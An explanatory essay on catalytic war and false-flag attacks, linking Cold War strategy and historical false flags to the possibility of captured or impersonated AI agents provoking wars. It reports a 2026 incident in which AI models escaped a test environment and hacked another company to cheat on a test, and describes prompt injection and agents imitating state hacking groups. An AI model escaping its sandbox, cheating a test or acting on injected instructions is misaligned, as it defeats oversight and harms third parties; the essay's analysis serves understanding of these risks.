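# Catalytic War and False-Flag Attacks Using Captured or Impersonated AI Agents

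## What is a catalytic war, and how could an AI agent start one?

A catalytic war is a war between two parties that a third party deliberately provokes for its own ends. Nuclear strategists used the term in the early 1960s, when their main fear was that a small or newly nuclear country would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst makes other substances react but remains unchanged itself. The third party similarly hopes to come through the war it starts unharmed.

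AI agents may offer a new way to start a catalytic war. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machines over many steps, with little human direction. A third party that captured one country's agent, or built a good imitation of it, could use it to attack a second country and let that country retaliate against the first. Nobody has documented a war that began this way. However, agents have broken into a real company, and researchers have had agents imitate national hacking groups in experiments. Whether these abilities could be used to start a war is still conjecture.

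### What counts as catalytic

The American strategist Herman Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, described countries that might "touch off a war between two other powers for purposes of their own", or worsen a crisis already under way. In his example, missiles from submarines destroy two of a country's cities, and the victim cannot tell who fired because several nations own submarines of that type. Kahn added that an obvious suspect might make matters worse, because a third power could then launch with less risk. He also thought that private groups with suitcase bombs might provoke a war between two nations, so the third party does not have to be a state.

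Donald Kobe (1962) devoted a journal article to the idea, *A theory of catalytic war*, but many considered it unworkable, as James Johnson (2021) acknowledges in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. Johnson argues that digital technology has made it more plausible. In a shorter version of his article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he also notes that no catalytic nuclear war ever took place.

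Most schemes to start a catalytic war rely on a false flag, an attack that its author disguises as someone else's work, though the definition does not strictly require one. John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010) gives the First World War as an example of Kahn's catalytic category, even though the assassins at Sarajevo were not posing as another country's men. An attack that uses someone else's AI agent does depend on the disguise.

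An accidental war differs from a catalytic one in that nobody set out to provoke it. Kahn lists unauthorised behaviour, misunderstood orders and lax discipline among its causes. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, disliked the phrase "accidental war" because he held that decisions cause wars and an accident can at most trigger a decision. He therefore treated third-party mischief alongside false alarms. A government facing sudden, ambiguous evidence of attack has the same choice to make whether a radar fault or a trick produced the evidence. It avoids both kinds of war in much the same way, by being able to wait before it responds.

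An incident in July 2026 shows how AI agents could start an accidental war rather than a catalytic one. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on the test. One researcher quoted in the article called the attack almost entirely self-directed, while another objected that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards. Either way, no third party was trying to set the two companies against each other, so if they had been hostile states, a war over the incident would have been accidental.

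Unlike the deceived government in a catalytic war, a government that stages a pretext knows the attack is fake. Kahn wrote of "arranged accidents", in which a large power that already wants to attack a small nuclear power fakes a missile launch by it, then uses the incident to justify an ultimatum or a forcible disarming. Only two parties take part, and the lie is meant for onlookers. Outsiders may struggle to tell a staged pretext from a catalytic war, because a country that announces an attack by its enemy's AI agent could be a victim or could have run the agent itself.

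The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" differently. In *Posturing for Peace?* (2010), he distinguishes three postures that regional nuclear powers adopt: catalytic, assured retaliation and asymmetric escalation. A country with a catalytic posture has a small number of nuclear weapons and uses them to get a superpower, usually the United States, to intervene on its behalf. MIT News gives his examples as Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, the posture makes sense only for a country that believes a reliable patron is available. On Narang's account, Pakistan gave it up in 1998 for asymmetric escalation, the threat to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack. Narang's third party is the patron, whom the small state wants to bring into a conflict on its side. Captured AI agents are relevant only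 to Kahn's sense of the term, in which the third party is the one causing the trouble.

### An invented case

Suppose two neighbouring countries are in a tense border dispute. One, the *owner*, has an AI agent that its military uses to break into foreign computer networks. The other, the *rival*, has caught this agent in its networks before and knows roughly how it behaves. A third country, the *instigator*, wants both too busy to oppose it elsewhere.

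The instigator steals a copy of the agent, runs it on rented servers and points it at the rival's power grid. On a January night the agent gets into the control systems and shuts the grid down. Hospitals run out of generator fuel and people die. The rival's investigators recognise the agent's tools and methods. They also find a credential, a secret such as a cryptographic key that proves an agent's authority to act for its owner. Within a day the rival bombs the base from which it believes the owner runs the agent. The owner didn't order the attack on the grid and doesn't know about it, so it sees the bombing as unprovoked and fires back.

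The owner could also be a company. The rival would then also have to infer which government was behind the company before it could decide which country to attack.

Johnson sketches a similar case in which a non-state group deceives two states at once. Each believes the other is attacking, and one strikes pre-emptively. In the grid case, the instigator has to fool only the rival, because the rival's sincere retaliation then misleads the owner.

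### Why an agent is unlike a stolen missile

An AI agent is built around a model, whose weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Software around the model supplies instructions, tools and accounts. The weights are ordinary data, and whoever has them can run a copy. A country can discover that missiles have been stolen by counting them, but it can't detect the copying of weights this way because the original stays in place. The owner in the invented case may therefore deny in good faith that the agent was its own, and be wrong.

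Many copies of an AI agent can run at once. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warns of a military version, in which one central server or identical AI systems direct many robots and a single attack could make them all fail together. Its worst case is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, causing large-scale friendly fire or attacks on civilians. An instigator could therefore do damage on a scale that once implied a large organisation.

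AI companies also sell access to the same model to many customers, and some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Investigators who recognise the model therefore know who made it, but may know very little about who was using it. Other evidence, such as server records and credentials, may narrow the list of suspects, though a third party can fake some kinds of evidence more easily than others.

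Because agents need little human direction, they make attribution, or working out who carried out an attack and on whose orders, even harder. If the rival finds what looks like the owner's agent in its power grid, there are at least four explanations: the owner ordered the attack, the agent went beyond its orders, somebody captured the agent, or somebody imitated it. In the first three cases the agent is the owner's, so even identifying it with certainty would leave the rival unsure whether the owner had done anything hostile.

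A guilty owner can exploit the same uncertainty. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, lists as one threat a human owner who denies responsibility for what an agent did. Such an owner would say the agent was stolen, just as an innocent owner would.

### Capture and impersonation

*Capture* means gaining control of a real copy of the agent. The instigator can steal the weights, seize a copy already running, or hijack the agent's instructions or accounts. Hijacking requires no access to the weights. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as though its owner had written it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of an injection in a data source used by many programming agents, which leads them to write security holes into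 their code. It also suggests that attackers may be able to co-opt other people's attack agents.

Hijacking an agent appeals to an instigator because the attack comes from the owner's own machines, but the owner keeps those machines and any records on them. A copy of the agent running on the instigator's servers leaves the owner no such records, but the instigator must explain away the unfamiliar servers or hope the rival mistakes them for the owner's.

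*Impersonation* means making a different system, or a human operation, look like the owner's agent without holding a copy. It includes another agent using a stolen credential, even though the credential is genuine. The best available experiment, reported in *Synthetic APTs* (2026), concerns the imitation of human hackers. Researchers gave AI agents the profiles of "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled and usually state-backed hacking groups. The agents produced indicators consistent with a group's documented signature at 55 to 80 percent precision, without specialised tradecraft. *Synthetic APTs* concludes that false-flag operations become trivially accessible to anyone with access to a model.

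That conclusion goes further than the result supports. The profiles came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and matching a public catalogue is easier than fooling an intelligence service that holds private evidence about the same group. The experiment also did not test whether one AI agent can pass for another. It does show that crude imitation takes little effort, which may be enough to fool a rival that already suspects the owner.

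An instigator also needs the victim to suspect a particular country. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* envisions agents spread around the world with few features that link them to their makers. Such agents would suit a country that wants to attack anonymously, but they would not start a war between two other countries unless the victim already suspected a particular culprit.

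### Five things that must all happen

For the attack on the grid to become a catalytic war, each of these has to occur:

1. The instigator obtains the owner's agent or imitates it.
2. The attack does serious harm.
3. The rival blames the owner.
4. The rival retaliates before it learns the truth.
5. The owner answers in kind.

An agent that succeeds at the first step can still fail at the second. In the military scenario of the *Synthetic APTs* experiments, the defenders had split their network into separate segments, which stopped every attack campaign, whichever hacking group the agent was imitating.

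In the third step, misidentification, the rival detects the attack and blames the wrong party. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a state in a two-sided confrontation could blame its opponent for a third party's cyber operation. The third party might see its operation as fairly harmless, so the error can cause escalation even when nobody wanted it. Johnson thinks this mistake is more likely in a crisis, when leaders expect the worst of each other and check less carefully.

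The fourth step depends on time pressure. Schelling argued that a country can wait for better evidence if delaying its strike by an hour would not put it at a disadvantage. When Hugging Face disclosed that its systems had been broken into, it suspected an AI agent, but it learned only the following week that the agent was OpenAI's. A government under pressure to respond within a day would have acted without that information.

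The fifth step, the owner's retaliation, is easy to overlook. If the owner protests its innocence and doesn't strike back, the instigator has caused a single strike but not a war. Kahn, quoted by Wohlstetter, observed that most people rank revenge below survival.

Suppose, for illustration, that an instigator makes the attempt and that each of the five steps has a probability of 0.5. The chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Even if every step is likely, at 0.8 each, the chance is only about 33 percent. A single unlikely step also lowers the chance sharply. With four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1, it is under 7 percent.

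Multiplying like this is correct only if each number is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. The steps are not independent, because a crisis between the owner and the rival would make several of them more likely at once. Suppose the first two steps stay at 0.5, while the last three each have a probability of 0.2 in calm times and 0.8 in a crisis, with calm and crisis equally common. Each step still averages 0.5, but the chance of the whole chain is now 6.5 percent, about double the earlier figure. An instigator can also choose to act during a crisis, when an attempt has a nearly 13 percent chance of causing a war, compared with 0.2 percent in calm times.

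Dependence can also make a catalytic war less likely. A more destructive attack gives the rival more reason to retaliate, but it also brings in more investigators and gives leaders more cause to hesitate. Kahn expected that governments with reliable control of their weapons would become "extraordinarily cautious" after a nuclear exchange and take care not to respond blindly.

If AI agents are cheap to copy, an instigator might be able to keep trying after a failure. Ten independent attempts, each with a 3 percent chance of success, would have roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one success. The attempts probably would not be independent, though, because a rival that has exposed one false flag will be slower to believe the next.

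## Why did Cold War strategists fear catalytic war, and why did many doubt it?

In an essay for the 1960 *Arms Control* issue of *Daedalus*, Herman Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war might start, roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. Accidents came first, followed by contests of nerve in which neither side backs down, deliberate calculation, the escalation of a smaller conflict, and finally catalytic war. He gave no figure for catalytic war. For accidental war, he said it would be hard to convince him that the chance was above 1 in 10 a year, though he thought nobody could estimate it realistically and that even 1 in 100 would be unsatisfactory. At 1 in 100 a year, the chance of at least one such war within fifty years is about 40 percent, so a cause that ranked below accident could still be worth guarding against.

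Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* came out the same year. It drew on lectures he gave at Princeton in 1959. According to John Wohlstetter, it sold 30,000 copies, and his ideas reached well beyond specialists. Two years later the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published Donald Kobe's eighteen-page article on the theory of catalytic war.

### Ambitious and desperate countries

Most people imagined the instigator as an ambitious country, perhaps third, fourth or fifth in the world, that would move up two places by getting the top two to destroy each other. In his Daedalus essay, Kahn found this hard to believe. The country would run an enormous risk to improve its rank, and he doubted that any government could agree on such a plan and carry it out. More importantly, he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt slow-reacting forces, with many checks before a decision for all-out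 war. He still accepted that a third country with enough weapons might succeed if it tried hard enough.

He took desperate countries more seriously. In one of his examples, India is losing a war against China and concludes that an American attack on China and Russia would save it. India would then consider any method of bringing about that attack as good as any other. A country that expects to lose anyway has much less reason to be deterred by the risk.

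In another of Kahn's examples, China is under pressure over Taiwan and tells the Soviet Union that it will attack the United States the next day. It adds that the Soviets might as well join in, because the Americans will strike them regardless. China relies on Moscow's belief that Washington will not bother to tell the two countries apart, and does not disguise who is attacking. Kahn admitted that the scenario seemed somewhat implausible as he had put it, but thought one could invent better versions.

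Kahn also used the term more broadly for any use of military or diplomatic power that draws in larger nations or widens a conflict. He counted the First World War as catalytic under this wider definition, with Serbia and Austria setting it off, but he also partly blamed the race to mobilise. The side that mobilised first was likely to win, so a defensive Russian mobilisation set off a German one. Some of his contemporaries feared that nuclear forces designed to react quickly would behave in the same way.

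### Forces that could not wait

A country that could lose its bombers on the ground has to decide quickly whether it is under attack. Both superpowers were in this position for much of the 1950s. The United States kept its bombers on a few crowded bases, some with about 120 bombers and tankers, and could get few bombers ready within six hours of a warning. Studies led by Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, found that as few as 30 bombs of 40 kilotons each could cripple the force. Soviet bombers were even more concentrated.

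Missiles threatened to make this worse, because a government that could lose all its bomber bases in one strike can't spend a day finding out who fired the first missile. In his Daedalus essay, Kahn imagined 300 Soviet missiles aimed at 50 American bomber bases, six to a base, each with an even chance of working. A base survives only if all six fail, a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The chance of destroying all 50 bases is therefore (63/64)⁵⁰, about 46 percent, which Kahn rounded up to better than even. He did not think a real attack would be so predictable, but he worried that Soviet leaders might treat it as a simple engineering problem, as many people did.

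The country that might be blamed for an attack also has a reason to act quickly. Kahn described an American submarine that accidentally fires missiles at the United States. The Soviet Union sees the explosions and may know that its own forces did not cause them, but it can't be sure that the Americans will wait to find out who did. The Americans may know what happened and still feel pressure to attack, because they can't tell what the Soviets have concluded. Kahn thought it might seem safer to strike than to "let precious minutes slip away" trying to persuade the other side.

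If a third country's submarine fires the missiles instead, this becomes a catalytic war, and the wrongly suspected country may strike first. In the hypothetical attack on the power grid, an owner of the AI that expected to be blamed might also attack its rival first.

Even a precaution could look like preparation for an attack. In April 1958 the Soviet delegate Arkady Sobolev asked the United Nations Security Council to imagine the United States and the Soviet Union both sending up bombers because of false radar signals. The two fleets would see each other over the Arctic, he said, and each side would naturally conclude that a real attack had begun. An instigator that could trigger such a sequence would therefore not have to deceive either government for long.

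Many people also expected the number of possible instigators to grow quickly. The American Academy and the National Planning Association suggested around this time that as many as ten more countries might become nuclear powers within five years unless governments agreed on controls. The British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow claimed in 1960 that a dozen or more states could get the bomb in perhaps six years.

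Nevil Shute had already combined these fears in his novel *On the Beach* (1957). In Schelling's summary of the plot, Albania bombs Naples and an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv. The Americans and British make threatening gestures at Cairo, and Egypt bombs Washington. Because the Egyptians are flying Soviet-built aircraft, the Americans mistakenly blame Russia and retaliate against it. A character later says that somebody had to make that decision "in a matter of minutes". Schelling found the plot a little too easy, since Shute had also made Russia and China eager for war from the start.

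In Shute's novel, Egypt isn't trying to start a war between the superpowers, so the war is not strictly catalytic. Egypt also hasn't stolen the aircraft. The Americans wrongly assume that whoever made a weapon must be using it. Investigators who recognised an AI model could likewise wrongly assume that its developer was using it.

### Means, evidence and risk

In *Nuclear Sharing* (1961), Albert Wohlstetter objected to treating the spread of nuclear weapons as a problem that began with the next country to get them. He thought the newest nuclear power was already a problem, even if it was an ally, because its weapons could divide the alliance and weaken its defences. But he did not think small nuclear forces could achieve much. In a 1967 lecture, he argued that their technical defects limited their use for drawing one great power into war with the other. He estimated that the Soviet Union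 needed only a small percentage of its forces to neutralise all of France's.

The many new nuclear powers that had been predicted did not appear either. In the 22 years after Britain's first test in 1952, only France, China and India followed with tests. An instigator also had to deliver a bomb to an American or Soviet target without revealing where it came from, which was beyond most countries that might have built one.

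A nuclear attack left evidence of its origin. Radar could show the direction bombers had come from, and a missile's path pointed back towards its launch site. A submarine's nationality was easier to hide, but few navies could launch missiles from submarines.

The size of the attack was another clue. American planners in the 1950s expected the Soviet Union to open a war with 500 to more than 1,000 bombers, so one or two explosions would have seemed a strange way to begin. Kahn thought an attack by a single aircraft was very unlikely to start a war. But size was a less reliable clue than it seemed, because if 30 bombs could cripple the American bomber force, a well-planned Soviet attack did not have to be enormous.

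An instigator that failed to hide its role would face one or both superpowers with a much weaker force. Even if it stayed hidden, it would still have to live through the war it had started. In *On the Beach*, the fallout eventually kills everybody, including the people of the countries that dropped the first bombs.

These objections apply best to an instigator that is careful and wants to survive, and less to Kahn's desperate country. They also depend on nuclear weapons being hard to get and to deliver secretly. If that changed, a government would still be protected to the extent that it could safely wait.

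### How secure forces buy time

Schelling explained that a country can protect its ability to retaliate in two ways. It can detect an attack early enough to launch its weapons before they are hit, or it can make sure that enough weapons survive, by putting missiles in hardened silos or submarines or by keeping some bombers in the air. Either may deter a deliberate attack. But when a warning is ambiguous, a country that relies on early detection has to launch within minutes or risk losing its forces, while a country with survivable weapons has time to check the origin of what Schelling called "accidents or mischief".

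Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that striking an innocent country costs 100 units of harm. If the suspect really is attacking, suppose that waiting costs *X* units more than striking at once. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is attacking. Striking at once is the less harmful choice, on average, only if

*pX* > 100(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > 100/(100 + *X*).

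If a government's forces were vulnerable, *X* might be 300, and it would strike if it thought the suspect was more than 25 percent likely to be guilty. If secure forces reduced *X* to 25, it would need to be more than 80 percent sure. An instigator could therefore provoke the vulnerable government just by raising a serious suspicion, but would need a convincing case to provoke the secure one.

Soviet leaders also benefit, because if they know that the Americans can safely wait, they have less reason to fear a panicked American strike and less reason to strike first. This answers Kahn's submarine example, where each country was in danger because it expected the other to be hasty.

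Schelling argued that keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, but could still make an accidental war less likely because the country would know that part of its force was safe. Similarly, he thought disarmament might reduce accidents, but a government with a small and vulnerable arsenal would be under more pressure to use it quickly.

Even if secure forces made it possible to wait, a president who had lost a city might retaliate early out of anger or because the public demanded it. Governments also sometimes benefit from seeming impatient. Kahn noted in his Daedalus essay that many Europeans opposed reliable limits on violence because they thought the fear of escalation restrained the Soviet Union.

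*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 critique of Schelling's work, points to such a tension. Schelling advocated both stability and coercion, and the United States pursued both, although they often conflicted. The critique also questions how hard stability is to achieve and whether it is always desirable. We can't tell from Cold War history how well secure forces protected against catalytic war, because there is no well-documented attempt to start a nuclear one.

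### What the superpowers did about it

Waiting is more useful if the two sides can talk. Schelling proposed that after an accident, or mischief by a third party, the United States and the Soviet Union should be able to show each other that neither was treating it as an attack. Saying that one knew it was an accident might calm the other side. If both countries had put their forces on high alert, whichever stood down first would be exposed, so he wanted them to work out beforehand how to stand down together. Observers might help by reporting home what the host country invited them to see. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and Morton Halperin started from the same premise, that enemies have a common interest in cooperating over their military forces.

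The two governments soon built part of what Schelling had asked for. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link that carried written messages by teleprinter. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending to the area were only going to investigate. Nobody was trying to start a war between the superpowers, but the message gave the kind of reassurance Schelling had in mind.

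In 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Soviet delegation went further and privately proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union try to prevent any "provocative attack" by a third nuclear power and retaliate jointly if one happened. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw the proposal as aimed at China, with which they wanted better relations, and they turned it down. Such a pact would also have worried Britain and France, American allies with their own nuclear weapons.

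A threat by Washington and Moscow to jointly punish any instigator might have deterred a third country. But the two would have had to agree on who was guilty, and either could have tried to use the pact against a country it already wanted to attack. An instigator that could frame a superpower could also have tried to frame another small country, so that both superpowers would retaliate against that country instead.

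The agreement the two governments signed in September 1971, the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, dealt with information instead. Each country promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to do so if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or if there were signs of interference with those systems. In any other unexplained nuclear incident, each was to act so as to reduce the chance that the other would misread its actions. These terms cover an attack by an unknown third party even before anyone has decided who carried it out.

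The United States also made its weapons harder for anyone else to use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, and later designs disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They guarded against theft and against unauthorised use by American or allied troops. A thief might still recover the nuclear material but could not simply set off the bomb, whereas an AI model's weights have no equivalent protection by default.

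### Johnson's revival of the idea

The Cold War measures assumed that an instigator would need a nuclear weapon. James Johnson argued in 2021 that an instigator may now have easier ways to start a nuclear war, such as a cyber operation or a disinformation campaign. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Arms Control Today's review of his later book *AI and the Bomb*, explains that even states and groups without nuclear weapons might use AI to exploit the arsenals of those that have them.

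If Johnson is right, many more actors have the means to try to start a catalytic war. They may also run less risk, because a cyber operation leaves no missile track and the attacker may never be identified. In the Modern War Institute version of his article, he concedes that an attack on early-warning satellites and radars would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, but he expects AI to lower that barrier.

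His most distinctive idea is the "double-sided catalytic attack", in which an instigator deceives two states at once. Unlike the owner in the power-grid example, both states have a grievance from the start, and each is likely to think the other's denial is a lie. If one puts its forces on alert to defend itself, the other may take this as a sign that more attacks are coming.

However, the instigator has to attempt two deceptions. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of success, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one state is fooled, but only a 25 percent chance that both are. Fooling one state may be enough to start a war. But two attacks leave more evidence than one, and if the states compare what happened to them, their matching denials may lead them to suspect a third party.

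Johnson offers three fictional scenarios. One is the double-sided attack, which uses methods such as data manipulation and a flood of false posts on social media. In another, tension between two states is already high when someone spreads false satellite images and other data suggesting that one is moving its mobile nuclear launchers. The other state can't verify the reports, comes under pressure from its military command, and strikes first.

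In the remaining scenario, State A hires hackers to make a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video, of State B's commanders planning an attack on State C. The hackers leak it into the AI-assisted systems that State C uses to collect and analyse intelligence. State C attacks State B, which escalates because it fears losing its leadership and the advantage of moving first.

The false satellite images are meant to appear during a crisis, and the double-sided attack benefits from the hasty attribution Johnson expects during a crisis. Only the deepfake scenario could begin in calm conditions, though he adds that a crisis could set off something similar. The deepfake scenario is also the hardest to believe, because State C goes to war with a nuclear-armed country over a video, apparently without asking anyone else whether it is genuine.

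Johnson's real examples are much milder. In 2016 a false news report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons led Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, to remind Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. In 2017 a fake video circulated on Russian social media with the claim that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. The first case shows that a false story can fool a senior minister into responding publicly, but neither case shows that one can get a government to launch an attack.

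Digital deception is cheaper than a nuclear attack, but it also gives leaders less reason to retaliate at once. In Kahn's best-known example, the victim has lost two cities and is looking for someone to punish. In Johnson's scenarios, a government has to be persuaded to start a war mostly because of what it thinks is about to happen. A captured AI agent that shut down a power grid and killed people would be a stronger provocation than a fake video, though still far weaker than a nuclear explosion.

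Whether leaders would wait depends on the conditions Schelling identified. Johnson says the danger is greatest when communications are compromised, nuclear forces are on high alert, leaders have little time, or commanders already have authority to launch. These all make it harder to check a report before acting on it. He is especially concerned about states that have weaker command systems and safeguards or think their survival is at stake, and gives North Korea, Pakistan and India as examples.

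His argument would apply more strongly to the largest nuclear powers if cyber operations could disable the forces meant to survive an attack. He suggests that missile submarines are open to malware during construction and when they dock for maintenance. A government that even suspected tampering with its submarines might be less willing to wait. But he reports no case in which anyone has used this possible weakness to disable a submarine's missiles.

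Johnson acknowledges that his scenarios could end differently. In the one with false launcher movements, technical analysis might expose the deception in time, or the accused state might reassure the other through diplomats or a back channel. He recommends stronger protection for nuclear systems against cyberattack, better launch procedures and authentication codes, and training to contain errors. The United States has begun a similar review. According to Arms Control Today, Congress ordered the Department of Defense to look for better safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken nuclear use, including use in response to a false warning. Former senator Sam Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, who lead the Nuclear Threat Initiative, have pressed other nuclear powers to carry out their own reviews.

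## What have past false-flag attacks achieved?

Nobody has documented an attempt to start a nuclear war with a false-flag attack, but governments have often disguised smaller attacks as someone else's work. They have mostly done so to create an excuse for a war they already wanted, or to hide their role in spying and sabotage. There is no confirmed case of a third party using a false-flag attack to trick two other countries into war. The nearest candidate is the bombing of a Hungarian city in 1941, and historians still disagree about whose aircraft dropped the bombs.

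The table compares eight cases. Kassa may not have been a false flag and Solar Sunrise was not one, but in both cases a government acted on a doubtful identification of the attacker.

| Case | Who posed as whom | Borrowed identity or equipment | How long the deception held | Did the wrong party suffer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gleiwitz, 1939 | German SS men as Polish saboteurs | A Polish broadcast and a prisoner's body | Many foreigners doubted it at once; an organiser confessed in 1945 | Yes, Germany invaded Poland |
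| Mainila, 1939 | Soviet forces as Finnish artillery | None beyond a village near the border | Finland refuted it at once | Yes, the Soviet Union invaded Finland |
| Kassa, 1941 | Unknown | Unknown, possibly captured aircraft | Still unresolved | Possibly, as Hungary attacked the Soviet Union |
| Egypt, 1954 | Israeli agents as local militants | No particular group's identity | About three weeks | No |
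| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Nobody, but officials took teenagers for Iraq | A network connection through Abu Dhabi | A few weeks | No |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | Russian military intelligence as North Korea | North Korean internet addresses and imitation code | About two weeks | No |
| Turla, exposed 2019 | Russian hackers behind an Iranian group | The group's real tools and servers | Unclear | No known retaliation |
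| Secret Blizzard, exposed 2024 | Russian hackers behind a Pakistani group | The group's real servers and malware | About two years before public exposure | No known retaliation |

### Excuses for war

On the evening of 31 August 1939, a small group of SS men seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a speech of three or four minutes. Their leader, Alfred Naujocks, said in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trials that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the German security police, had ordered him about three weeks before the raid to make it look as though Poles had attacked the station. By his account, Heydrich told him that "actual proof of these attacks of the Poles is needed for the foreign press".

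The proof was to include a body, so the Gestapo, the secret state police, supplied an unconscious prisoner whose face was smeared with blood, and Naujocks had him laid at the station entrance. The prisoner was Franciszek Honiok, a Silesian farmer known for his Polish sympathies, whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. Naujocks also heard the Gestapo's chief, Heinrich Müller, discuss a second incident, for which Müller planned to dress 12 or 13 condemned prisoners in Polish uniforms and leave them dead on the ground.

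Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Hitler cited the border incidents in a speech that day without naming Gleiwitz. German officials brought American correspondents to the scene but let no neutral party investigate in detail, and many people abroad were sceptical. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that the credibility of the pretext did not matter, because nobody would ask the victor whether he had told the truth.

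The Soviet Union used an even simpler method against Finland. On 26 November 1939, seven shells landed near the Soviet border village of Mainila, and Moscow said Finnish guns had fired them and killed Soviet soldiers. Three Finnish observation posts had seen the shells fall about 800 metres inside Soviet territory, and Finnish border guards had heard the firing from the Soviet side. Finland's commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, had already pulled his artillery back out of range to prevent this kind of incident. The Finns proposed a neutral investigation, but the Soviet government refused, broke off relations on 29 November and invaded the following day. The historian Pavel Aptekar later found no casualties recorded in the daily reports of the Soviet units in the area.

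Finland had a very strong defence. It had witnesses, its guns were in the wrong place to have fired, and it offered to let outsiders check. None of this helped, because the Soviet leaders already knew Finland was innocent. Evidence of innocence can stop a war only if the accuser has made an honest mistake. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models blame mathematically but leaves out cases in which the accuser knows the accused did not attack.

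We can learn little from Gleiwitz and Mainila about how hard it is to deceive a government. Both operations were crude and war followed each, but Germany and the Soviet Union would probably have found other excuses if the operations had failed.

### The bombing of Kassa

On 26 June 1941, four days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, three unidentified aircraft bombed the Hungarian city of Kassa (now Košice, Slovakia). They killed and wounded more than a dozen people. Hungary had broken off diplomatic relations with Moscow but had not joined the war. On 23 June, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had told Hungary's envoy that the Soviet Union had no hostile intentions and would not object if Hungary took territory from Romania.

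The news reached Budapest at 1:45 p.m., along with reports of Russian writing on some of the bomb fragments. By about 2 p.m. the chief of the general staff, Henrik Werth, and the defence minister, Károly Bartha, had gone to Hungary's regent, Admiral Miklós Horthy, to insist that the Soviet Union was responsible. Both men already wanted to enter the war. Horthy ordered air strikes, and Hungarian aircraft bombed the Soviet town of Stanyslaviv at dawn the next day. At 10 a.m., about 20 hours after the first report, Prime Minister László Bárdossy announced on the radio that Hungary was at war.

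Hungary's leaders did very little checking in those 20 hours. Bárdossy had kept Molotov's offer from his ministers when they met on 23 June. István Bethlen, a former prime minister whose advice Horthy usually valued, wrote to him that the bombing was probably an accident, but Horthy did not read the letter until after the declaration. According to the diary of a foreign ministry official, Bárdossy considered the matter settled because the chief of staff had decided it was the Russians and the regent believed it. Edith Eger, who grew up in Kassa, remembered that nobody there believed the official account, but they could not refute it.

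The Soviet Union had little reason to attack Hungary deliberately, as it was already losing badly to Germany and had just tried to keep Hungary neutral. Its pilots may have bombed Kassa by mistake while looking for Prešov, a nearby city in Slovakia, which had joined the German side, but *Analysis of the bombing of Kassa (Košice) based on Slovak archival sources* offers evidence against this. Slovak records show almost no Soviet air activity over the country in June and July 1941, and no bombing. If Soviet crews had missed a Slovak target on 26 June, it is odd that none came back. The study concludes that an accident is unlikely and that the attackers, whoever they were, must have known which city they were bombing.

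Soviet historians preferred to blame Germany, saying it had flown captured Soviet aircraft to provoke Hungary. At Nuremberg, Soviet prosecutors produced a statement in which Hungary's former intelligence chief, István Újszászy, said that German and Hungarian officers had plotted the raid and used German aircraft with Soviet markings. He may have made the statement under duress. Ádám Krúdy, who commanded the local airfield, reportedly identified the bombers as German Heinkels, but nobody has found his written report.

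Physical evidence counts against the use of German aircraft. The bombs seem to have weighed 100 kilograms, but the German air force normally used 50- and 250-kilogram bombs, and its aircraft had no racks for Soviet ones. Most witnesses couldn't identify the planes, although local pilots and anti-aircraft gunners knew the sight and sound of German types. A German crew flying a captured Soviet bomber would explain both facts. The bomber would leave much the same wreckage and bomb fragments if a Soviet crew flew it, so investigators can't tell from these clues who sent it. An investigator who finds an owner's real AI agent in a rival's network would face a similar difficulty.

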